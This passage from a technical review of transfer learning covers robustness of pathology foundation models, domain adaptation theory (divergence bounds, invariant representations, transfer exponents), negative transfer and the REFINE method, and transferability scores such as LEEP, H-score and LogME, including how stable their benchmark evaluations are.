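Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat to all 48 combinations of encoder, aggregator and dataset. The AUCC fell in 34 and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. The largest gain was 7.8 points, for CONCH with TransMIL on CAMELYON16. The largest loss was 8.5 points, for KEEP with ABMIL on TCGA-BRCA. ComBat lowered the AUCC in most of the tests on TCGA-BRCA, where CONCH and KEEP had been robust without it.

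Correcting for differences between hospitals by subtracting each hospital's average can remove information about the disease. Suppose a feature equals +1 for malignant tissue and −1 for benign tissue, regardless of the hospital. If hospital A supplies only malignant slides and hospital B only benign ones, the hospital averages are +1 and −1, and subtracting them turns every value into zero. A method that uses the diagnosis to preserve biological differences faces the same problem, since the data can't show whether the hospital or the disease caused the difference.

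When the correlation is weaker, the two effects can be separated, but the estimates are uncertain if there are few slides. This could explain the losses, though Carretero and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest more generally that ComBat may remove information useful for diagnosis.

### Fine-tuning encoders for robustness

Another approach is to change the encoder itself before anyone adapts it to a target task. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, applied one fine-tuning method to ten pathology encoders. The method needs no labels and aims to make the features less sensitive to scanners and stains. The averages over the ten encoders were:

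| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PathoROB robustness index | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured gene activity (HEST) | 0.398 | 0.411 |
| Score on 63 slide-level tasks (Patho-Bench) | 54.9 | 56.6 |

Robustness improved for every encoder, and accuracy generally improved too, so hospital information can be removed without losing useful biological information. The paper reports a 43% increase in performance, but this figure matches the average improvement in each encoder's combined rank on three benchmarks. The scores themselves improved much less, by 0.013 in the gene-activity correlation and 1.7 points on the slide-level tasks.

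Fine-tuning had a larger effect on how the features were organised. Filiot and colleagues grouped lymph node images from five Dutch centres by their Phikon-v2 features. They then measured how well the groups matched the medical centre and the presence of cancer, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Before fine-tuning, the score was 0.46 for medical centre and 0.00 for cancer. Afterwards, it was 0.01 and 0.67. The improvement extended to new hospitals, since none of the five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

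Filiot and colleagues argue that this kind of robustness requires changes deep in the network. In one encoder, changing the scanner seemed to shift all features by a similar amount, which a simple subtraction should correct. But the fine-tuned encoder could match images of the same tissue from different scanners about eight layers earlier than the original could. This shows where the fine-tuned network became more robust, but the experiment did not compare fine-tuning with a simple correction of the features. ComBat's mixed results are consistent with the argument but do not prove it.

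The work comes from Waiv, a company that develops pathology encoders, and the main text does not describe the fine-tuning method. Waiv released two encoders that other researchers can test. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, provide some independent support for the general idea. They trained a small correction to an encoder's weights on strongly altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features.

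Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness index does not directly measure how well a diagnostic model will work at a new hospital. Their other benchmarks measure accuracy but do not control the correlation between hospital and diagnosis. Repeating Carretero and colleagues' experiment with the encoders before and after fine-tuning would show whether models built on the fine-tuned versions rely less on the hospital.

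### Sarcoma slides with different stains and scanners

Encoders can cope well with changes in appearance when the task is to recognise the same disease under different conditions. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on sarcomas (rare soft-tissue tumours) and conditions that resemble them, varying the staining and the scanner in controlled experiments. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were encouragingly robust to both.

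This result is compatible with the failures at other hospitals, since pretraining can help with unfamiliar stains even if it does not remove a correlation between stain and disease from the fine-tuning data. Chai and colleagues also found that the models became more robust when the training data included a small number of slides with different stains, which a laboratory could produce by restaining or rescanning some of its own.

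## When source and target tasks are compatible

Developers often call two tasks compatible when they expect a model for one to help with the other. The word can mean at least three things:

- *Similar inputs.* The distribution P(X) is nearly the same in both tasks.
- *A similar relation between input and label.* An input has the same label in both tasks, so P(Y | X) is nearly the same.
- *Sufficient features.* Some head on the source model's encoder predicts the target labels accurately.

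Source and target tasks can be compatible because their inputs are similar, because their labels are the same, or because an encoder pretrained on the source is a good starting point for the target. Any of these can hold without the others. Two projects could use the same chest X-rays, one to find pneumonia and the other to find fractures, so the inputs match but the labels do not. Photographs and cartoons of cats and dogs look different but have the same labels. ImageNet and satellite images differ in both inputs and labels, yet ImageNet encoders are good starting points for satellite images. Much of the theory of transfer concerns the first two kinds of compatibility, while putting a new head on a pretrained encoder depends on the third.

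### A bound on target error

The best-known result covers a classifier that a developer trains on the source task and then uses on the target task without any fine-tuning. Both tasks have the same two labels, and the classifier h comes from a fixed class H, such as all linear classifiers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

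- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target inputs that h gets wrong.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two input distributions. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The largest gap between these shares, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½ d(S, T), which lies between 0 and 1.
- λ is the lowest value of ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*) that a single classifier h\* in H can reach on the two tasks.

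With a source error of 5%, a half-divergence of 0.10 and a λ of 0.04, the target error is at most 19%.

The proof takes three steps. On target inputs, the error of h is at most the error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree. Switching from target inputs to source inputs changes that rate by at most ½ d(S, T). On source inputs, h and h\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

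A developer can estimate the first two terms of the bound without target labels, but λ depends on those labels. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled inputs from both tasks and a classifier trained to tell them apart. If the best such classifier is wrong on 30% of the inputs from each task, the estimated half-divergence is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4. Finding the best classifier exactly is usually intractable, so practical estimates are approximate.

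An extreme case shows how much can depend on λ. Suppose the source and target tasks have identical inputs but opposite binary labels. The divergence is 0, because any two classifiers disagree equally often on both tasks. Every classifier is wrong about each input in exactly one of the tasks, so its two errors add up to 1 and λ = 1. A perfect source classifier is therefore wrong on every target input, and its target error of 1 equals the bound, which is the sum of the source error (0), the divergence (0) and λ (1).

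A pretrained encoder's features would be sufficient for this target task, even though every label is reversed. Flipping the sign of the head's output turns the perfect source classifier into a perfect target classifier, and linear probing could learn to do this from a few labelled examples.

### Aligned features can raise target error

Training an encoder to make source and target features look alike while keeping source error low can increase target error, even though the bound seems to support it. A common method trains a second network to predict which task a set of features came from, while the encoder learns to make this prediction impossible. Matching the features removes the divergence, but Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that λ also depends on the encoder and can rise as a result.

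In their counterexample, the source inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. The target inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both tasks. Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input:

| Task | Input | Label | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
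| Source | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Target | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Target | 1.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Both sets of features are now uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the divergence is 0. But the labels are reversed, so λ has risen from 0 to 1, and every reduction in source error raises the target error by the same amount.

A different encoder would have aligned the features without harm. If the encoder maps each target input x to 2 − x, the target features again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 1.25 becomes 0.75 and the labels agree with those of the source task. The unlabelled target inputs give no reason to choose this encoder over the harmful one.

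Alignment also causes errors when classes occur at different rates in the two tasks. In the pneumonia data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH showed the disease. If the features are perfectly aligned, a classifier flags the same share of X-rays at both. A classifier that makes no mistakes at Mount Sinai therefore flags 34.2% of the X-rays at NIH and is wrong on at least 33% of them. For any classifier that uses these features, the error rates at the two hospital systems add up to at least 33 percentage points.

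Zhao and colleagues prove a general version that also covers partial alignment:

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ · (D_labels − D_features)²

D_labels is the Jensen–Shannon distance (which ranges from 0 to 1) between the two tasks' label distributions, and D_features is the same distance between their feature distributions. The inequality holds when D_labels is at least as large as D_features. For the pneumonia data with perfect alignment, it gives a minimum of only about 8 points, so the direct count is stronger there. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ.

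Experiments on handwritten and street-number digits fit the theory. In four transfers between three datasets, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations of alignment training and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The datasets contain each digit in different proportions, but they differ in other ways too, so the fall may have more than one cause.

### What unlabelled target data cannot reveal

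*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which a small divergence and an unchanged labelling rule are not enough for successful transfer. Source and target inputs alternate along a line, like the odd and even numbers. Every source input has label 0 and every target input has label 1. No input occurs in both tasks, so no input changes its label, and the shift counts as a covariate shift. H contains the classifiers that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

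With 1,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs, any interval of the line contains nearly equal shares of both, so the half-divergence is only 0.001. Each task has a threshold that classifies all its inputs correctly. But a classifier that is perfect on the source task is wrong on at least 999 of the 1,000 target inputs, and λ = 0.999.

Suppose instead that every target input had label 0. The source classifier that always outputs 0 would also be perfect on the target task. A developer with labelled source data and unlabelled target data would have the same data in both cases, so no algorithm could determine from it whether transfer will succeed, however many unlabelled inputs it had. The same paper proves that a small λ and an unchanged labelling rule aren't enough either if the input distributions are far apart. Reweighting the source examples to resemble the target inputs can help greatly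 on one task and do great harm on another that looks identical without labels.

These are worst cases, and real images rarely alternate so neatly. But the pathology encoders came close to the same problem whenever the hospital and the diagnosis coincided. Ruling out such cases requires some target labels. A developer who fine-tunes has labels for the target task but may have none for the deployment data.

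### How much a source example is worth

A large divergence does not rule out transfer, because the bound is only an upper limit on target error. Suppose the label changes at 0.5, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The half-divergence for threshold classifiers is at least 0.25, so the bound allows up to a quarter of the predictions to be wrong. Yet half of the source examples fall in the target range and are as useful as target examples, so the target error approaches zero as their number grows.

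Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure compatibility by how quickly source data reduces target error. Write E(h) for the excess error of h, meaning its error minus that of the best classifier in H. The transfer exponent from source to target is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies:

C · E_S(h) ≥ E_T(h)^ρ for every h in H

With ρ = 1, halving the limit on the source excess error also halves the limit on the target excess error. With ρ = 2, the source limit has to fall to a quarter to halve the target limit. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets this as an effective sample size: n source examples contribute about as much as n^(1/ρ) target examples, apart from constants. For example, 10,000 source examples are worth about 10,000 target examples at ρ = 1, 100 at ρ = 2, and 10 at ρ = 4.

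The exponent can differ between the two directions of transfer. Suppose the label changes at 0 and the target inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The source inputs have the same density below 0, but above 0 their density is proportional to their distance from 0. A threshold at 0.1 then has a target error of 5% and a source error of 0.5%. Moving it to 0.01 reduces the target error tenfold and the source error a hundredfold, so ρ = 2. This happens because the source data has few examples just above 0, where they are needed to place the threshold precisely. In the other direction ρ = 1, because the target inputs are common on both sides of 0. Symmetric measures such as the divergence can't represent this difference.

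The exponent can also be below 1, in which case source examples are worth more than target examples. This can happen if the source inputs cluster around the point where the label changes, or if the source labels are less noisy, as with laboratory data used for a task in the field.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that, in the worst case, no method can beat learning from the more informative dataset alone by more than a constant factor. With ρ = 2, for example, a million source examples are about as informative as 1,000 target examples. A developer who already has 10,000 target labels therefore can't count on the source data to help much.

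All of this assumes that the best source classifier is also the best target classifier. If it is not, more source data cannot remove its excess error on the target task. *Model Zoo* (2021) distinguishes this fixed error from the inefficiency of source examples when the exponent is high. With flipped labels, the fixed error is 100%. Developers also can't determine the exponent from a dataset, since it depends on the unknown best classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe give procedures that don't require estimating the exponent, but describe them as theoretical.

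### What a frozen encoder leaves out

For a linear probe on a pretrained encoder, trained with squared error, the expected excess error on the target task has two parts:

excess error ≈ min over w of E[(w · φ(X) − f\*(X))²] + σ² · p / n

Here f\*(X) is the correct value for input X, σ² is the variance of the label noise, p is the number of features and n is the number of fine-tuning examples. The first part is the error from what the frozen features cannot express, which stays the same however many examples there are. The second is the error from estimating the head's weights from limited data.

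A made-up example shows how the two parts trade off. The encoder has 500 features that leave an error of 0.04, the label noise has a variance of 0.1, and the error of a model trained from scratch falls as 5/√n.

| Fine-tuning examples | Missing from the features | Cost of limited data | Linear probe, total | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.158 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
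| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.0405 | 0.016 |

An encoder that is a good choice with 1,000 examples can be a poor one with 100,000. Full fine-tuning can reduce the error caused by the encoder's features by changing them, but it risks distorting them.

### Negative transfer

Negative transfer means that the adapted model has a higher expected error on the target task than a model trained from scratch on the same fine-tuning data:

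error_T(adapted model) > error_T(model from scratch)

The comparison therefore involves a source model, a target task, an adaptation method, an amount of data and a baseline. Changing any of them can change the answer, so "these tasks are incompatible" is rarely a complete statement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, likewise separate the transferability of a dataset from that of a particular model. (Scores such as LEEP, H-score and LogME try to estimate the latter without fine-tuning.)

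The advantage of fine-tuning over retraining depended heavily on the amount of target data in *Using the SEKF to Transfer NN Models of Dynamical Systems* (2026), which fitted neural networks to physical systems. For a damped spring, retraining gave 6.6 times the test loss of fine-tuning with 10 samples from the target system, but the two were about equal with 1,000. A second system showed a similar but weaker pattern that was not statistically significant. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) shows theoretically that transfer helps most when the tasks are similar and target examples are few. With enough examples, training from scratch can do better if the source model's features contain noise that interferes with the target task.

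Comparing an adapted model with a weak baseline could hide negative transfer. In linear regression with more weights than examples, fine-tuning leaves part of the source weights unchanged, which can make starting from a poor source model worse than starting from zero. But starting from zero is itself no better than ridge regression, which penalises large weights, with a well-tuned penalty. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) therefore uses tuned ridge regression as its baseline.

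### Residual Feature Integration

If the frozen features lack something that the target task needs, a developer can train a second encoder to supply it. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, propose a method of this kind called REFINE, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026:

1. Freeze the source model and compute its features φ(x) for each fine-tuning example.
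2. Add a small new encoder h, which receives the original input x.
3. Join the two sets of features and train h together with a head on the combined list.

In the version they analyse, the prediction is v · φ(x) + u · h(x), where v and u are learned weights. If φ is useless, h can learn the whole task from the input. If φ is nearly sufficient, h has to learn only the residual, which is the difference between the correct value and the best linear probe's prediction.

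The guarantee makes this precise for target functions with β degrees of smoothness and d input coordinates. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the expected excess error is at most:

r^(2d/(2β+d)) · n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n

The number r measures how large and how rough the residual is. With d = 3 and β = 1.5, the first term is r/√n, so features that reduce r to a tenth also reduce this term to a tenth. If r is large, the first term is the usual rate for training from scratch. Xu and colleagues conclude that REFINE matches the better of linear probing and training from scratch over a class of target functions.

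The proof assumes regression with squared error, a smooth residual, and training that finds the network with the lowest training error. The faster rate also requires the size of h to suit r, which the developer does not know in advance. Because the guarantee is only about rates, REFINE can still be worse by a constant factor on any particular dataset. Useless features also still add p/n to the error.

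The experiments include such a case. The table shows average accuracy on the target task. In the last row, the source data was CIFAR-10 with 80% of its labels flipped at random.

| Transfer | From scratch | Linear probing | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 38.9% | 43.1% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 48.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.4% |
| USPS to MNIST (digits) | 62.1% | 67.0% | 64.8% | 70.0% |
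| DVD to electronics reviews | 68.5% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 70.3% |
| Mislabelled CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 56.6% |

REFINE beat training from scratch on six of the seven transfers between ordinary datasets, sometimes by less than the variation between runs. On the seventh, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, it was 2.2 points worse, which is negative transfer by the paper's definition, though far milder than with the other methods. The paper describes the from-scratch baseline inconsistently, in one place as reusing pretrained features. But the baseline's accuracy hardly changed when the source labels were corrupted, as expected of a model that does not use the source data.

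A larger head did not make up for the lack of a second encoder. On the electronics reviews, making a small network on top of the frozen features up to 500 times larger left its accuracy at 65–66%, which is consistent with the features lacking information.

These were mostly small networks with low accuracy, so the results may not carry over to large pretrained encoders. One test used such an encoder, scGPT, which learned from the gene activity of single cells without their positions. The task was to identify regions of a human lymph node from 1,000 labelled cells. Heads on the frozen features reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.24 to 0.29. With the cells' positions as extra input, a network trained from scratch reached about 0.47 and REFINE about 0.52. Most of the gap probably comes from this extra input, so the test is weak evidence about negative transfer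 in general.

### Compatible on average but not for every group

The verdict on a source model can also depend on which accuracy the developer measures. Xu and colleagues report the accuracy on the worst class for each transfer, and for CIFAR-10 to STL-10 it changes the picture:

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 48.7% | 26.8% |
| Linear probing | 50.3% | 18.9% |
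| LoRA | 50.8% | 5.7% |
| REFINE | 53.4% | 26.0% |

The source model improved average accuracy with every method, but worst-class accuracy fell by 21 points with LoRA and 8 points with linear probing. The paper does not identify the worst class, which might be weak because STL-10 has a class for monkeys and CIFAR-10 does not.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Suppose a model that uses a pretrained encoder's features has an error of 1% on a group with 95% of the examples and 60% on the remaining 5%, for an average of about 4%. A model trained from scratch with an error of 8% on both groups has twice the average error, but its worst-group error is 8% instead of 60%.

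The bound of Ben-David and colleagues describes the same problem for a change between fine-tuning and deployment, if the fine-tuning data is treated as the source task. In the cats and dogs example, where the link between animal and background reverses in deployment, an encoder that represents only the background has λ = 1, because the fine-tuning and deployment errors of any classifier on its features add up to at least 1. Yet a head on those features has an error of only 10% on the fine-tuning distribution, so the source model would look compatible in ordinary tests.

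If the encoder also represents the animal's shape, which is wrong 15% of the time in both cases, λ falls to 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, and a robust head exists. Ordinary training would still produce a head that relies on the background. REFINE does not prevent this, because its second encoder learns from the same labels and its guarantee covers only new examples from the fine-tuning distribution. The retinal encoder RETFound's features were sufficient in this limited sense, since a small head on them did well on new photographs from India but poorly on those from France.

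## Scores for choosing a pretrained model

Fine-tuning a source model on the target task directly tests how well it transfers, but doing this for every candidate is slow. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning one image network on a dataset of aircraft photographs took 161,000 seconds, or nearly two days, including a search over 49 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. At that rate, ten candidates would take more than two weeks.

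A transferability score is meant to predict how well a pretrained model will perform after fine-tuning, using much less computation than fine-tuning itself. The developer runs each source model once over the labelled target examples, computes the score from its outputs or features, and fine-tunes only the models that score well. LogME, a score proposed by You et al., took 50 seconds to compute on an image task, 37 of them spent running the images through the network. The relative saving was smaller for a language model, which took 1,157 seconds to score and 100,200 to fine-tune, because running the model over the text was slow.

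### Comparing a score with fine-tuning results

To judge a score, researchers fine-tune all the candidates anyway and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by fine-tuned accuracy. The usual measure is Kendall's τ. A pair of models is concordant if the one with the higher score also has the higher accuracy, and discordant if it has the lower accuracy. For M models without ties:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (M(M − 1)/2)

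τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. A τ of 0.5 means the higher-scoring model is better in 75% of pairs.

Developers care most about the best models, so many studies use τ_w, a version of τ that weights each pair of models by 1/r + 1/s, where r and s are their ranks by accuracy. Suppose a score ranks four models correctly except for swapping two neighbours. Whichever two it swaps, 83% of the pairs are still in the right order and τ is 0.67. But τ_w is 0.52 if the score swaps the best two and 0.81 if it swaps the worst two. τ_w therefore can't be converted into a share of correct pairs, although You et al. convert it that way.

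Relative top-1 accuracy measures how much accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong model, which neither version does. It is the accuracy of the top-scoring model divided by that of the most accurate one. If the chosen model reaches 88% and the best reaches 90%, the result is 0.98, even if several other models lie between them.

### LEEP on four images

LEEP, short for Log Expected Empirical Prediction, uses the source model's original classes as clues to the target labels. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, compute it in three steps:

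1. Run the source model on each target image xᵢ and record the probability θ(xᵢ)_z that it gives to each source class z.
2. Estimate how often each target label y goes with each source class: P̂(y | z) = Σ θ(xᵢ)_z over images with label y, divided by Σ θ(xᵢ)_z over all images.
3. Use these estimates to predict the labels, and average the logarithm of the probability given to each correct label:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ ln [ Σ_z P̂(yᵢ | z) · θ(xᵢ)_z ]

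The score is never above zero, and higher is better. For example, take four images and a source model with two classes:

| Image | Target label | Source class 1 | Source class 2 | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 3 and 4 | B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

The probabilities for source class 1 add up to 2, and 1.8 of that comes from images with label A, so P̂(A | 1) = 0.9. Similarly, P̂(A | 2) = 0.1. The probability of label A for the first image is then 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. By symmetry, the correct label has this probability for every image, so the score is ln 0.82 = −0.198. A source model that gave both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image would score ln 0.5 = −0.693.

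The calculation ignores what the source classes mean. Suppose label A is "cat", label B is "dog", both cats are indoors and both dogs are outdoors. A source model that detects only the background and one that detects only the animal could both produce the probabilities in the table, and both would score −0.198. If the cats are outdoors and the dogs indoors in deployment, the first model's probability for the correct label falls to 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18, while the second model's stays at 0.82.

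LEEP can even rank the worse model higher. In the earlier example, the background was right for 90% of the fine-tuning photographs and the animal's shape for 85%. If each source model always gives one class a probability of 1, LEEP is −0.33 for the background model and −0.42 for the shape model. Any score that uses only the features and labels of the fine-tuning examples has the same limitation, because it must give two encoders with identical features on those examples the same score, even if they perform differently in the new domain.

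A balanced sample would distinguish the two models. With one image for each combination of animal and background, the background model's score drops to −0.693 and the animal model's score stays at −0.198. Like most methods for improving worst-group accuracy, balancing the sample requires the developer to know which spurious feature to balance.

### What LEEP leaves out

LEEP does not require training a head. Its value is at most the average log-likelihood that the best retrained head could achieve on the same examples, provided that the head can reproduce LEEP's own predictions. *PACTran* (2022) objects that LEEP estimates P̂(y | z) and evaluates the predictions on the same data, so it behaves more like a training error than an error on new examples.

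LEEP needs a source model with classes, so it can't score encoders trained without labels. It can also do badly when the source classes have little to do with the target task. You et al. found that, on a dataset of textures, LEEP's ranking of ten ImageNet models was negatively correlated with their fine-tuned accuracy. A later variant, NLEEP, replaces the source classes with clusters found in the target images' features.

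How well a score predicts accuracy also depends on how the model is adapted. Nguyen and colleagues ranked nine ImageNet models for transfer to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. LEEP predicted the accuracy of linear probes well, but LEEP, two rival scores and ImageNet accuracy all failed to predict the accuracy of full fine-tuning well. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned accuracy is sensitive to the network's architecture and size, which these measures do not take into account.

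### H-score and LogME

H-score, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2019, works directly on the features φ(X). It compares the variation between classes with the total variation:

H = trace[ cov(φ(X))⁻¹ · cov(E[φ(X) | Y]) ]

E[φ(X) | Y] is the average feature vector of each class. With a single feature, H is the share of its variance that the class explains. If cats average +1 and dogs −1, and the two are equally common, the variance between classes is 1. If the variance within each class is also 1, H = 1/2. If it is 0.25, H = 1/1.25 = 0.8. With several features, the inverse covariance matrix accounts for correlation between them, so a near copy of an existing feature adds little to H.

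H-score uses the covariance matrix of the encoder's features, which is hard to estimate from few examples. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with only 27 labelled images, some weighted sum of the features will usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. A good fit is therefore little evidence of the encoder's quality. Ibrahim and colleagues found that H-score is unreliable in such cases and that regularising the covariance estimate improves its rankings.

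LogME deals with overfitting by averaging over all possible heads instead of choosing the best one. It treats the labels y as a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and computes the probability density of the labels (the "evidence"):

p(y | F) = ∫ p(y | F, w) · p(w) dw

F is the matrix of features, with one row per example. The head's weights w have a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/α, and the noise has variance 1/β. The integral has an exact solution. For n examples and D features:

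ln p(y | F) = (n/2) ln β + (D/2) ln α − (n/2) ln 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2)‖m‖² − ½ ln |A|

where A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy. LogME is the maximum of this expression over α and β, divided by n. For a classification task, the method codes each class as a column of zeros and ones, treats it as a regression and averages the results.

A small example shows how the average penalises useless features. Take two images with labels +1 and −1, and fix α = β = 1. The log evidence per image is −1.42 with no feature, −1.36 with a feature whose values are +1 and −1, and −1.69 with a feature whose value is 1 for both images. The best head gives this last, useless feature zero weight and fits as well as it would without it. The evidence still falls because most of the other possible heads use the feature and predict worse.

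Kaichao You and colleagues tested LogME on ten models pretrained on ImageNet and nine target datasets. LogME's τ_w was higher than LEEP's on every dataset and never much below 0.5. LogME also works for regression and for models trained without labels.

### Anticipating the changes that fine-tuning makes

LEEP, H-score and LogME all describe the source model before fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning changes the features, and some later scores are designed to anticipate this. Late in training, a network's features for each class tend to gather around a single point, and NCTI measures how far the source model's features are from that state. SFDA projects the features onto directions that separate the classes better, then gives more weight to the examples that remain hard to classify. LPFU adds gradient information, which indicates how the model would start to adapt.

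SFDA, which simulates fine-tuning, can fail on small datasets. When the features outnumber the examples in each class, its projection can move all images of a class to the same point. Every source model then looks perfect, so the score can't rank them.

### The 715,000 variations

By 2022, papers on these scores contradicted one another about which was best. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy et al., 2022) examined how much such conclusions depend on experimental design. It compared LEEP, NLEEP, H-score, LogME and GBC, which measures how much the classes overlap in the source model's feature space.

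One set of experiments compared source datasets for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. The team trained one model on each of 17 datasets and used every dataset in turn as the target, with the other 16 models as candidates. The other set compared architectures for image classification, using 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet and nine target datasets. In both sets, the team varied the target, the pool of candidates (11 of the 16 segmentation models or 14 of the 19 classification networks) and the measure of success. This gave about 715,000 combinations from only 443 fine-tuned models, so the combinations overlap heavily and are far from independent.

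The table shows how often each score was the best of the five.

| Score | Choosing source data for segmentation | Choosing an architecture for classification |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% |
| H-score | 18% | 3% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% |
| NLEEP | 4% | 73% |

NLEEP came last in one setting and first in the other. The target dataset had the largest effect on how the five scores ranked. When only the target changed, the average correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.23 for segmentation and 0.62 for classification. The measure of success could also change which score came first. In the classification experiments, NLEEP was best in at least 80% of cases by each of the three correlation measures. By relative top-1 accuracy, however, LogME was best in 53% of cases and NLEEP in 30%.

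Agostinelli and colleagues also examined a common test in which the source model is fixed and the score is used to predict which target task it will suit best. Researchers often create the target tasks by drawing random subsets of the classes in one dataset. Nguyen and colleagues did this with subsets of 2 to 100 classes from CIFAR-100 and found correlations above 0.94 between LEEP and accuracy. But a task with more classes is usually harder, so the number of classes alone predicts accuracy well. In Agostinelli and colleagues' version of the test, the number of classes had an average τ_w of 0.87, against 0.88 for LEEP. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's average fell to 0.42.

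### A fixed ranking as a baseline

In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) found a similar weakness in the standard test of scores for choosing source models. SITE stands for source-independent transferability estimation, which doesn't require the source data. The test uses 11 convolutional networks, seven of them ResNets or DenseNets of different sizes. ResNet-152, the largest ResNet, was the most accurate model on eight of ten target datasets.

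They therefore tried a fixed ranking that ignores the target task. It starts with ResNet-152, alternates between the two families in order of size, and puts the remaining networks at the end. The table gives τ_w for six target datasets.

| Ranking method | Aircraft | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Textures | Food | Pets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
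| LogME | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| NLEEP | −0.51 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| H-score | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The fixed ranking has an unfair advantage if its design drew on results from the same benchmark, and it might do worse on new datasets. Its success still means that a high τ_w on this test is not evidence that a score measures anything specific to the target task. When Singh and colleagues removed four large ResNets and DenseNets, leaving seven networks, most scores did much worse. They all fell below 0.6 except on the textures and pets datasets.

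The gap between two models' scores was also a poor guide to the gap in their accuracy. On the pets dataset, a LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of either 2.5 or 0.5 percentage points. A developer can't tell from the score gap whether the higher-scoring model is worth extra computing costs.

### Surgical videos and similar candidates

Differences between candidates also mattered in a test on recognising the phase of an operation from each frame of a surgical video. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (Singh, Li and Al Khalil, 2025) compared 15 source models on the private RAMIE dataset and 12 on the public AutoLaparo dataset. The candidates included general image models and models pretrained on surgical or endoscopic images.

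At first sight, LogME did very well, with a τ_w of about 0.83 on both datasets. H-score was weakly related to accuracy, and a third score, TransRate, tended to rank the better models lower. But LogME's result depended on a few candidates:

| Dataset | Candidates | LogME's τ_w |
|---|---|---|
| RAMIE | All 15 | 0.84 |
| RAMIE | Without the best three | 0.24 |
| RAMIE | Without the best three and the worst three | −0.07 |
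| AutoLaparo | All 12 | 0.83 |
| AutoLaparo | Without the best one | 0.36 |

LogME could separate strong models from weak ones but could not rank those in between. The last RAMIE result is imprecise because it includes only nine models. The ordinary τ for nine models in random order has a standard deviation of about 0.27, so a value of −0.07 is compatible with a modest positive relationship. The drop from 0.84 is still too large to dismiss, and it came from removing the models that a developer would most want to find.

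### Eight medical targets

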